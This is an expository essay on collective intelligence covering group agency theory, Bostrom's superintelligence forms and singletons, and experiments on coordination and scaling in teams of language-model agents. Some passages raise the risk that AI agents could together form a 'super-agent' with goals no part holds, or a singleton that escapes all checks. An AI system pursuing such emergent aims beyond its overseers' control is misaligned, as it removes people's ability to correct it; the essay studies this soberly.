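# Powerful collective intelligences and the loss of individual identity

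## What a collective intelligence is and why some people fear it

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, as distinct from the ability of any one member. A company that designs telephones, an army and a field of research all have it, since no single employee, soldier or scientist could do the whole job. Philosophers and AI researchers have asked when such a group behaves like one agent with its own aims, and what then happens to the people in it. These questions are old for states and companies, but they have taken on new forms because some groups now consist partly or wholly of AI systems, and because some writers expect that people will one day be able to copy minds or join them together.

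In September 2024, for example, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told office staff in a memo to come in five days a week from January 2025, up from at least three. Fortune (2024) reported that the anonymous job review site Blind polled 2,585 verified Amazon employees a day after the memo, and 73% were considering another job because of the policy. GeekWire reported that 91% were dissatisfied, but warned that unscientific polls like this one mostly draw people who are already upset. The true figure may well be lower. Still, anyone who had tried to predict Amazon's policy by asking its staff what they wanted would probably have been wrong.

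Jassy did want the rule, though, and it is easy to explain why an organisation follows its boss against the wishes of its staff. The AI industry is harder to explain. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI development might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories may not speak for most of their colleagues, and they did not say that they opposed their employers' plans. But if they are right about the pressure, even the people who seem to be in charge cannot set the pace by themselves.

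### Groups that behave like agents

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) first define a single agent by its behaviour, as something that responds rationally to some goal. They express the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Under their main notion of rationality, no available policy has higher expected utility than the agent's own, given how everything else works. This definition alone would count a stone as an agent, because a stone maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. So they require a non-trivial agent's policy to differ between at least two possible settings of the surroundings.

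A collective agent is then a group whose joint behaviour one can predict well by treating it as a single agent pursuing a goal. The members need not share that goal. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with actor-critic learning, a standard method of training AI systems by reward, which uses two components, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses an action *a*, and a reward *r* follows. The actor's goal is a high score *y* = *q*(*a*) from the critic, and the critic's goal is only to keep its scores close to the actual rewards. Neither component has *r* as its goal, but together they act to maximise *r*.

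Many philosophers require more than goal-driven behaviour before they will call a group an agent, for instance that its members share intentions or keep one another's thinking in mind. A market would presumably fail that test. Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that goal-driven behaviour is all there is to agency, and their thin notion leaves open whether a group has experiences or deserves rights. It seems to be enough for questions of safety, because a group that reliably steers towards some outcome will get there more often than it would by chance, whether or not it has an inner life. Jørgensen and colleagues particularly fear that several simple AI systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" with goals and abilities that none of them has separately.

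A collective can have a good aim that its members lack. A hospital can work steadily at curing the sick even if half of its staff are there for the salary. Whether a collective has its own aim is a separate question from its alignment, which is the degree to which a system, whether an AI model or an institution, does what the people it should serve want. The hospital may be well aligned and a tobacco company badly aligned, though both are collective agents in the same sense.

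### Three forms of superintelligence

How much a group can do is separate from whether it is an agent. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could greatly outperform the best human minds across many general fields. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across very many fields.

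No present company or state meets that last standard, because Bostrom defined it as exceeding the best that exists today. His example of something that would meet it is a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion were as gifted as Newton or Einstein, the planet's seven quadrillion inhabitants would include 700,000 such people alive at the same time.

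The forms suit different kinds of work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, points out that a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner. Groups do best on jobs that split into parts which people can work on at the same time and check separately. But they have to spend time communicating, and they are often slow. If a thief takes chewing gum from a shop owned by the American retailer Target, an employee may step in, but no faster than any other individual would. The organisation's thinking went into the procedures that put the employee there, perhaps years earlier.

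Readers of that post disputed whether more minds would help as much as the crowded planet suggests. One commenter used four lists of important advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists rose. The commenter thought this happened because people in a large field are unable to notice and absorb its results. Others thought the easy discoveries had already been made. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each new experiment was far harder than the last. Another commenter pointed out that the known facts fit either explanation.

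A collective superintelligence would also not necessarily have good sense. Bostrom imagined an organisation that could run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but collapsed because it neglected a risk to its own survival.

### How closely the members are bound

Bostrom also thought that a collective whose members become ever more closely integrated might at some point become one large mind. This suggests a scale of integration, and the collectives discussed here fall at roughly four points on it.

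Institutions of people, such as companies, states, churches and markets, are the loosest collective intelligences. Law, wages and loyalty hold them together, and their members also have lives outside them. Teams of AI agents, with or without human colleagues, are the next loosest. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and messages to take actions over many steps to finish a task. An AI organisation is a group of agents with different roles and a common goal. Both institutions and AI teams exist today.

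Groups of copies are tighter, because the members start out with the same memories and values. For human minds, such groups are hypothetical, since they would require emulations, programs that reproduce the working of a particular human brain and can be copied like any other file. For AI, they are already partly real, since a developer can run many instances of one model at once. A team of such instances belongs in two of these categories. The tightest form is mind coalescence, in which direct connections join two or more minds, up to full merger into one. It remains speculative.

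The word superorganism can apply at different points on the scale. It means a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, as ants do for a colony and as copied minds might do for one another, a possibility the researcher Carl Shulman has explored. Humans come closer to this than one might expect. Kesebir (2019), in *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms*, uses a looser test with five parts: communication that integrates the members, means of acting as one, little inherited variation within the group, a common fate, and ways of settling conflicts in the group's favour. She finds a version of each in human groups, though with culture in place of genes. In one experiment she cites, psychology students went along with a group of fellow psychology students 58% of the time, but with a group of ancient history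 students only 8% of the time.

Threats bring out this tendency. Kesebir's example is George W. Bush's approval rating, which rose from 51% to 90% in September 2001. That is good evidence that people rally round a leader, but very weak evidence that they would die for the group. War is a better example because some soldiers do die for their group, but war is unusual, and Kesebir says the effect weakens in times of peace and plenty.

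### From Hobbes to the singleton

Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* in 1651 by describing the state as an artificial man that people had made for their own protection. Lawyers came to think of companies in a similar way. Stewart Kyd's treatise of 1794, the first in English on the subject, defined a corporation as "a collection of many individuals united into one body". In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), machines that cannot act alone conquer mankind by using men as their organs. In 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, foresaw a governing machine that would make the state the best-informed player in every human game, able to offer all the others a choice between ruin and planned co-operation. He wrote that Hobbes's Leviathan was "nothing but a pleasant joke" by comparison. Dubarle was reviewing a book by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control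 and communication in animals and machines. Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) but thought such a machine far too crude to rule anybody. He feared that some people would use it to control the rest, and added that corporations, armies and government bureaus were already "machines of flesh and blood" whenever they used people as cogs. Others welcomed the idea of a larger mind. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected evolution to lead human thought to join into a single layer around the Earth. More recently, the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has described the internet as the beginning of a global brain, and has been hopeful about it.

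Dubarle's world state would be an example of what Bostrom later named a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, or a population with no ordinary government whose members had all come to hold the same basic values. Bostrom found the idea attractive because any singleton could solve problems of global coordination such as arms races, and he thought one would more likely than not eventually form. He also saw that a bad singleton would escape the usual checks on a bad state, because no rival would overtake it and its people would have nowhere to emigrate to.

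### Four claims inside one fear

People who fear powerful collectives often run several things together. Four claims are worth separating:

1. Groups can have aims of their own, which few or none of their members hold.
2. Groups can be far more capable than their members.
3. Members can lose the power to correct the group or to leave it.
4. Members can cease to be distinct individuals.

In the most frightening scenarios, all four claims hold. Amazon is far from such a case. It can do things that no employee could do, and it has at least one policy that many employees seem to dislike, but they can quit, as most of those polled were thinking of doing, and each is still a separate person. An argument for one claim therefore does not establish the others, and it is easy enough to find or invent cases where only one holds.

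In some voting paradoxes, a parish committee of three that votes issue by issue adopts a plan that none of its members would have chosen. The plan can be attributed only to the committee as a whole. Yet the committee is no cleverer than its members, and any of them can resign at any time.

Science is more or less the opposite. Physicists and botanists together know and do what no individual could, but it is hard to name a single goal that would let an outsider predict what they will all do next year. People often leave the profession, and they keep their individual identities both while they are in it and afterward.

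A group can become trapped without being clever or sharing a purpose. Imagine fishing villages around a lake whose stock is shrinking. A crew that holds back leaves its fish to the other crews, so nobody holds back, and the villages together manage the lake worse than one sensible owner would. No village can fix this alone, and none can do without fishing. Jørgensen and colleagues mention the same danger for AI agents, which may each act rationally and together quickly exhaust a shared resource. The race that the AI employees described in July 2026 works the same way, except that its participants are extremely capable.

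The claim that distinct individuals are lost is the hardest to separate from the others. Suppose two friends who want the same things join their brains through a link. A timer cuts the link every evening, and each friend then decides afresh whether to rejoin. While the link is on, there may be one person instead of two. That person need not be any cleverer than the friends were, has no aims that they lacked, and becomes two people again every evening. Military drill can feel faintly like this. Kesebir quotes the historian William McNeill, who said that drill gave him "a strange sense of personal enlargement", and drill is also temporary. Without the timer, however, the claims are no longer independent, because a complete and permanent merger leaves nobody who could ask to get out.

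## How a group can have aims that its members do not share

Suppose three people own a small company and also work in it. They have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable, and otherwise not. The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagined that the three then form these opinions:

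| | Is the danger serious? | Would the guard work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each worker rejects one of the conditions and therefore, reasoning correctly, rejects the sacrifice. But each condition passes by two votes to one, so if the company votes on the conditions and acts on the results, it gives up the pay rise, which all three workers think is a mistake. If it votes directly on the sacrifice, it keeps the pay rise, but the workers can't justify the decision as a group because a majority of them believes that each condition is met.

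Legal scholars had already noticed something similar in courts with several judges. In an example from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and a third finds both. The defendant wins if the judges vote on liability and loses if they vote issue by issue, although the judges' opinions are the same either way. This case differs from that of the workers, none of whom agrees with the sacrifice, because the third judge does agree that the defendant is liable.

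### Why a better voting rule does not help

It is natural to hope that a cleverer aggregation rule, meaning the procedure that turns members' judgments into the group's judgment, would avoid the trouble. List and Pettit proved that this hope fails under fairly mild conditions. They wanted the group's judgments to be complete, so that for every proposition before it the group accepts either the proposition or its negation. They also wanted them to be consistent, so that it never accepts both, and deductively closed, so that it accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted. They then put three conditions on the rule itself:

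- **Universal domain.** The rule has to work for every possible combination of opinions, provided each member's own opinions are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- **Anonymity.** If two members swap all their opinions, the result stays the same.
- **Systematicity.** The group's view of a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

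The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who must judge two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. No aggregation rule can satisfy all three conditions and always give such a group complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments. The result covers majority voting, two-thirds majorities, unanimity and any other rule that treats all people alike and all propositions alike.

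To prove this for a group of three, suppose the first member accepts both P and Q, the second only P, and the third only Q. Then P, Q, and the claim that P and Q are not both true each have two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept that P and Q are both true, even though it has rejected P. Adding pairs of members with opposite views extends the proof to any larger odd number. In a group with an even number of members, an exact tie over "P and Q" is enough to cause a contradiction.

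Real groups do reach coherent decisions, and List and Pettit explained how by asking which requirement each group gives up. In some groups, the members can be arranged from left to right so that, for any proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. If the number of members is odd, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose opinions are consistent. Discussion might produce this pattern of opinions, but not reliably. Other groups give up anonymity and let one person, or a few, decide. Company directors have roughly this power, though shareholders can revolt.

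A group can also leave some questions open. If it has *k* propositions to judge, it can avoid contradictions by accepting only those that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. The three workers face four propositions, so they would need more than three-quarters support, which means all three must agree. They would agree to keep the pay rise but would have no common view of the danger, the guard or the loss. That might suit three people, but List and Pettit thought most groups that waited for such agreement would be unable to get anything done. They also rejected tolerating contradictions or ignoring what the group's own judgments imply, because the resulting judgments could hardly guide action.

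The remaining option is to relax systematicity. A group can treat some questions as prior, vote only on those, and accept whatever follows. The workers do this if they vote on the three conditions and then give up the pay rise. But it is hard to agree on which questions come first. A worker who is sure the sacrifice would be wrong may reasonably think the company should revise its opinion of the guard instead.

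List and Pettit built a larger argument on this in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They preferred giving up systematicity to the alternatives, and a group that does so will sometimes hold views that most or all of its members reject. Its views can also change with the procedure it uses, even if its members and their opinions stay the same. Polling the members on a question is therefore not enough to predict the group's view on it. List and Pettit concluded that the group has attitudes of its own and is an agent in its own right.

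The argument is more convincing for groups that last than for a single vote. In one example from a 2002 article, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it cannot borrow and a majority opposes the cuts, the party must overrule that majority or reverse one of its earlier votes. But some groups never have to depart from their members' views to stay consistent, such as a party whose members happen to line up from left to right.

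Pettit thinks a group consists only of its members and the way they have organised themselves, but that one still cannot infer the group's attitudes directly from theirs. He rejects a view that the philosopher Leo Townsend describes, called animation theory, on which a transcendent force brings a group to life as a single centre of agency. Pettit finds that idea intolerably mysterious.

### The individualist objection

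Many philosophers think that a group is not an additional agent alongside its members. Kirk Ludwig begins with cases such as two people painting a house together, where nobody feels the need to count the pair as a third agent. In a review of Ludwig's second book on collective action, *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, Bratman describes the book's main concern as the continuity between such cases and what we say about corporations and nation states. If Ludwig is right, an institution is a more complicated case of people acting together, in which they hold offices and act on one another's behalf.

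Rupert points out in *Against Group Cognitive States* that English speakers readily say that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system, or that England wants to keep the pound, but that one can still wonder whether this is literally true. In *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, Rupert (2019) treats it as a question for the philosophy of cognitive science about what evidence would show that a court or a labour union has mental states beyond those of its members. The voting paradox does not obviously provide such evidence. It shows that a procedure can produce a result nobody wanted, but a roulette wheel can do the same without having mental states.

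Another objection is that people may misreport their opinions to get the outcome they want. Suppose that the workers will vote on the three conditions, and that Worker 1 cares only about keeping the pay rise. If Worker 1 falsely says that the danger is not serious, that condition loses by two votes to one and the sacrifice fails. Worker 2 or Worker 3 could do the same with a different condition. Any one of these lies would make the group do what its members want. *Collective agency and positive political theory* (Moen, 2024) contrasts List and Pettit with political scientists who study legislatures and parties as collections of individuals. These political scientists usually take the same voting problems as evidence that groups are not rational decision-makers.

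This objection seems good for a small committee that votes on everything in one evening, but weaker where members cannot see what their votes will lead to. Nobody in the political party knew in January what the question would be in September, so nobody could have voted strategically about it. Some members also care about the reasons their group gives, and might be embarrassed to deny an obvious danger in front of colleagues. Lying can also fail to prevent outcomes that nobody wants. If the three workers would all have accepted a cheaper guard, but each lied about a different condition to block the expensive one, they might come away with a false idea of what their colleagues believe and never discuss the cheaper one.

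List has since tried to reconcile his view with individualism. In 2013, he and Kai Spiekermann argued that social facts depend entirely on individuals, but that a group-level explanation is the right one when a pattern would survive changes in the individuals behind it. For example, a tax office could replace all its staff over ten years and still collect tax in April. A complete list of the staff's beliefs in any one year would leave out this stability. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, asks whether group agency is real or just a fiction. People who have to deal with a powerful group may be able to leave that question open if they can find out how well treating the group as an agent predicts what it will do.

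### Testing a group by changing its circumstances

In their account of collective agency, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond compare how a group and a single agent would respond to interventions, which are deliberate changes to some part of the situation. They do this because past behaviour alone is a poor guide to goals. A shop that cuts its prices every January may want new customers, or it may want to empty its stockroom. If a flood empties the stockroom in December and the shop cuts its prices anyway, the second explanation looks wrong.

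One way to define a collective agent starts with a detailed causal model in which every member of the group has its own goal and way of choosing. A simpler model replaces the group with one agent, and a translation maps outcomes and interventions in the detailed model to those in the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if both models give the same probabilities for the outcomes under every intervention that the translation covers. The group is a collective agent if such a model exists and its single agent responds rationally to some goal.

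In the actor-critic system, where the actor wants high scores and the critic wants accurate ones, one can check this by hand. Suppose that the actor chooses between two actions, 0 and 1, and the world then ends up in state 0 or state 1. Let *s*₀ and *s*₁ be the chances of reaching state 1 after each action, and *r*₀ and *r*₁ the chances of a reward in each state. The critic's scores are most accurate, in the sense of having the smallest squared error, when the score for action *a* equals the expected reward:

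*q*(*a*) = *r*₀(1 − *s*ₐ) + *r*₁*s*ₐ

The actor then picks the action with the higher score. A single agent that cared only about reward would compare the same two quantities and make the same choice, whatever the four chances are. For example, suppose *s*₀ = 0.3, *s*₁ = 0.6, *r*₀ = 0.2 and *r*₁ = 0.9. The critic's scores are 0.41 for action 0 and 0.62 for action 1, so the system chooses action 1. If someone swaps the two reward chances, the scores become 0.69 and 0.48, and the system switches to action 0, which is now more likely to bring reward.

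Researchers have a standard method that uses a causal diagram to determine whether an agent has an incentive to influence something. When they apply it to the actor and the critic separately, neither seems to have an incentive to influence the state of the world. The whole system does have one, because some states yield more reward than others, so an engineer who inspected the parts one at a time would miss this incentive.

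The equivalence depends on the critic updating its scores when the rewards change. If someone froze the scores before swapping the rewards, the actor would keep choosing action 1 and receive less reward. Jørgensen and colleagues' models describe a system after its parts have adjusted to one another, and do not cover the learning before that.

Even agents with a shared goal can fail the test. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 and 1, but two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0 because neither gains by switching alone. They count as a collective agent only if each chooses on the assumption that the other will then adapt. So a common goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for collective agency in this sense,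 and a developer who gives every agent in a team the same instructions may not get a collective agent.

### When a group cannot be an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues prove a result that could help show in advance that a group will not turn into an agent. Roughly, a group cannot adapt if none of its parts does. The result assumes that every part follows a fixed policy, which would stay the same however one changed the workings of everything around it. It also assumes that the simple model is a valid abstraction, that it keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends, and that changes one could make in the detailed model cover its full range of interventions. Under these assumptions, the group is not a non-trivial agent.

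The condition about information is needed because a vague description can make a fixed rule look flexible. Suppose a clerk always approves red forms and rejects blue ones, and an observer records the clerk's decisions but not the colours. If more blue forms start to arrive, the clerk will seem to be getting stricter, and the observer may suspect a motive. An observer who also recorded the colours would see that the clerk was still following the same rule.

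The clerk reacts to each form, but the policy is fixed because the clerk would keep the same rule even if approving red forms became ruinous. Teams of trained AI agents presumably do not usually meet this condition, since different training conditions would have given them different policies. The proposition therefore gives little reassurance about the systems that people worry about most. It is a start on a theory of when group agency cannot arise, but Jørgensen and colleagues say that a more complete theory is still needed.

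### Five countries that vote on pollution

Few groups will match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close a match can be. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The smallest country had 99 citizens and the largest had 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen benefits from their own country's pollution *q*, with diminishing returns, and is harmed by the world total *Q*. The citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person.

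An intervention lowers some citizens' *a*, making pollution less attractive to them, as a tax or a campaign might. In the detailed model, all 1,000 citizens respond to one another until nobody would gain by acting differently. The simple model has only five players, each a country with a utility of the same form as a citizen's. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries', then tested it on 500 new ones.

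They repeated this for three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best strategy, and the country chooses the level that gives its citizens the highest total utility. Under median voting, it chooses the middle vote. Under a random dictator, it picks one citizen at random and chooses the level that person wants. The table shows the mean absolute error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the pollution level from before the intervention. For the random dictator, that level is averaged over many draws.

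| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with each country as one agent | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result was close to guaranteed, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a formula of the same form as the country's. The single-agent model is therefore exactly right, and the small remaining error comes from estimation. The median result is more informative, because no such calculation guaranteed that the model would work. With a random dictator, treating each country as an agent was worse than assuming that the intervention did nothing, even though Jørgensen and colleagues supplied one of the parameters to give the model a better chance.

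The dictatorship fails because the dictator changes from one draw to the next, so the country has no lasting aim that an outsider could learn. Each dictator is still goal-directed, and if the model included which citizens had won the draw, each country would fit its formula exactly. The citizens are the same people under all three rules, so how far their country behaves like one agent depends on how it counts their votes.

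This is a toy model. Jørgensen and colleagues say they put simplicity ahead of realism, and they describe VCG voting in particular as unrealistic. The simulated citizens calculate perfectly and have no parties, newspapers or lobbyists. The simulation therefore provides hardly any evidence about how real countries behave, though it does show that one can quantify collective agency. The simulated countries' aims are also not very different from those of their citizens. Under VCG, the country's aim is the sum of its citizens' preferences, and under median voting it is roughly what the median citizen prefers. The actor-critic system is a better example of a group with an aim that none of its members has.

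### Coordination among language models

Researchers rarely have a causal model of the goals of the language models in a group. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied only their behaviour. Ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. They could not talk, did not know how many others were playing, and were told only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten give the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so with a target of 203 they would alternate between 200 and 210 forever. The group can succeed only if some agents behave differently from the rest.

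Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several things provide together and none provides alone. If two people each toss a coin, seeing one coin tells you nothing about whether the two match, but seeing both tells you for certain. For each pair of agents, Riedl measured how well their current guesses predict their next pair of guesses, and split that information into four parts:

*I* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *Red* + *Syn*

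*U*₁ and *U*₂ are what only the first agent and only the second agent provide, *Red* is the redundancy, which either one provides, and *Syn* is the synergy. A second measure takes how well the group's total error predicts its next error, and subtracts how well each agent's guess predicts it:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

*V* is the group's error and *X*ₖ is the guess of agent *k*. If *S* is positive, the group as a whole carries information about its future that its members do not account for individually. Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data to check that they were not just noise or the result of each agent following its own habits.

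He ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt only explained the game. The second gave every agent a persona, with a name, a job, a personality and values. Some agents adopted their personas, and one explained its strategy by citing its experience of "corraling cattle or wrangling numbers". The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Riedl found synergy under all three prompts with both measures, but the evidence from the second measure is less clear. Only about 3.5% of the individual groups passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The result became overwhelming only when he pooled the evidence from all the groups, and he notes that such quantities are hard to estimate from short games.

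The difference between the prompts is more convincing. Riedl also measured how well sets of three agents jointly predicted the group's next error. This measure was about zero under the plain and persona prompts. It was clearly positive when the prompt told agents to think about the others, and those agents also settled into more stable and distinct roles. Even then, three agents predicted little more than the best two of them. The agents seem to have mostly adjusted to the same group signal rather than formed elaborate partnerships.

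These groups did not win significantly more often than the others. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own. Groups did better when they had both, and each raised the benefit of the other by about 27%. This fits research on human teams, whose members need to agree on the goal and contribute different things. Riedl found similar patterns with three other capable models, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting and undershooting. Riedl's results all come from one game and from models that are now long outdated.

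*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents Riedl's experiment as a model for checking claims that a team of AI agents is more than the sum of its parts. Developers often make such claims because the team scored well. The check seems sensible, but a group can have either synergy or agency without the other. The two coins, for example, have perfect synergy but no aim. Riedl warns against treating synergy as evidence of sophisticated cognition or consciousness, and synergy also appears in models of how diseases spread. Conversely, a country of 1,000 identical citizens who vote by median would easily pass Jørgensen and colleagues' test but show no synergy, because any one citizen could provide all the information that the others could.

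Riedl's measure can detect whether a group's members depend on one another, using only a record of what the group did. The causal test detects whether the group steers towards something, but it requires someone to interfere with the group, or at least a good model of what would happen if they did. One could try both on the guessing game. For the causal test, an experimenter might fix three agents' guesses at a large number and watch whether the other seven lower theirs to compensate, as a single player controlling all seven would.

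## How much more a group can do than its members

How much a group can do beyond its members depends on the task. Ten people can move a pile of bricks much faster than one, but ten people sharing a chessboard may play no better than the best of them. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how the members' contributions combine. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) applies his scheme to teams of AI models. In an additive task, such as moving bricks, the contributions add up. In a disjunctive task, the group succeeds if one member finds the answer and the others recognise it. In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' estimates. In a conjunctive task, the group does only as well as its weakest member, as when one bad step ruins a long calculation.

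### Where the advantage comes from

Parallel work helps with solving problems as well as laying bricks. If ten people work separately on a puzzle, and each has an independent 20% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). But the group also has to recognize the right answer. That is easier for mathematicians, who can usually check a proof, than for a jury, which can't check its verdict against a known answer.

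Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this on 13 small AI models, in teams of up to 30 identical agents. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34% of the time on average, and at least one agent in a team of 30 was right 54% of the time. But when the teams went with their most common answer, they did hardly better than a single agent. If the answer a model gives most often is wrong, adding copies makes that answer more likely to win the vote. Most of the models answered before giving an explanation, so these scores are far below what AI can do today, but voting would have the same problem with any model whose most common answer is wrong.

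Specialisation lets a group do things that no amount of parallel guessing would achieve. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives the example of DNA. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data revealed constraints on the molecule's structure, and James Watson and Francis Crick, who had different theoretical tools, used them to work out the double helix. People specialise partly because learning a field takes years. An AI model already knows something about nearly every field, so it may gain less from specialising. But it can process only a limited amount of text at once, and dividing a long job lets each agent concentrate on its own part.

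A group can also cancel out its members' errors. When Francis Galton collected fairgoers' guesses of the weight of an ox in 1907, the guesses varied widely, but their median was within 0.8% of the truth. Suppose that each visitor to such a fair is typically wrong by 50 kg, and is as likely to guess too high as too low. If the errors are independent, the average of *N* guesses is typically wrong by only 50/√*N* kg. Now suppose that the errors have a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because everyone is judging by the same misleading coat. The crowd is then only as accurate as a smaller crowd of independent people, whose number is

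*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation.

| People guessing | Typical error if independent | Typical error if *ρ* = 0.25 | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 kg | 50 kg | 1 |
| 4 | 25 kg | 33.1 kg | 2.3 |
| 25 | 10 kg | 26.5 kg | 3.6 |
| 100 | 5 kg | 25.4 kg | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 kg | 25.0 kg | 4.0 |

However large the crowd grows, its average can't be more accurate than that of 1/*ρ* independent people, which here means four. Going from 100 guessers to 10,000 improves the average's accuracy by less than half a kilogram.

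Copies of one AI model are an extreme case of a group whose members share the same errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič also asked their agents for rough estimates of quantities in physics, geography and demographics. About 87% of the squared error came from biases that a model repeated every time it answered the same question, so averaging many answers reduced the error by only about 6%. A single agent came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 31.6% of the time, and a team of 30 did so 33.4% of the time. Their earlier paper, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), proposed a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. They found that only teams of different models avoided a hard limit.

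### The argument for diversity

If correlated errors limit a group, including different kinds of members should help. Singer and Garzino Demo go further, arguing that deep scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from varied teams of AI agents than from a single superintelligent model. They rely partly on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which says that on sufficiently hard problems a diverse group can be expected to outperform a group of the best individual solvers. The intuition is that the best solvers may all use much the same method and so get stuck in the same place, in which case three of them will be little better than one. A weaker solver with a different method might get past that point and hand the problem back to them.

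Diversity may also stop a group from settling on an answer too early. For decades, most doctors blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, and an influential study in the mid-20th century seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept looking, and in the 1980s they found the bacterium responsible. Singer and Garzino Demo add that a community can have cautious members who keep it accurate and speculative members who find new ideas, although one person would struggle to be both.

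The historical examples are less persuasive than the theorem because they were chosen from dissenters who turned out to be right. Most unpopular hypotheses are presumably unpopular for good reasons, and a community that kept pursuing them all would waste a lot of effort. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney's *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on human and AI groups, concludes that diversity helps up to a point, after which the friction it causes outweighs the benefits.

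Experiments on diversity in teams of AI models also give mixed results. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents that differed as much as the design allowed did better than 16 identical ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a team of five different models beat every one of its members at rough estimates, but on questions with a definite answer their mixed teams did no better than the strongest member. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), teams that searched the web under a leader scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average when they mixed models than when they used only the stronger model. Diversity seems most useful among members of similar ability, since a much weaker model probably contributes more mistakes than new ideas.

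### Costs that grow with size

A group of 10 has 45 pairs of members who might need to talk, and a group of 100 has 4,950. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns a team of AI agents took to finish a task grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team would about triple the turns. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the amount of text its agents processed grew with the square of their number, while performance rose at first and then fell. On web development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the text processed per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. This figure doesn't measure the quality of the websites, and larger teams may still have produced better ones.

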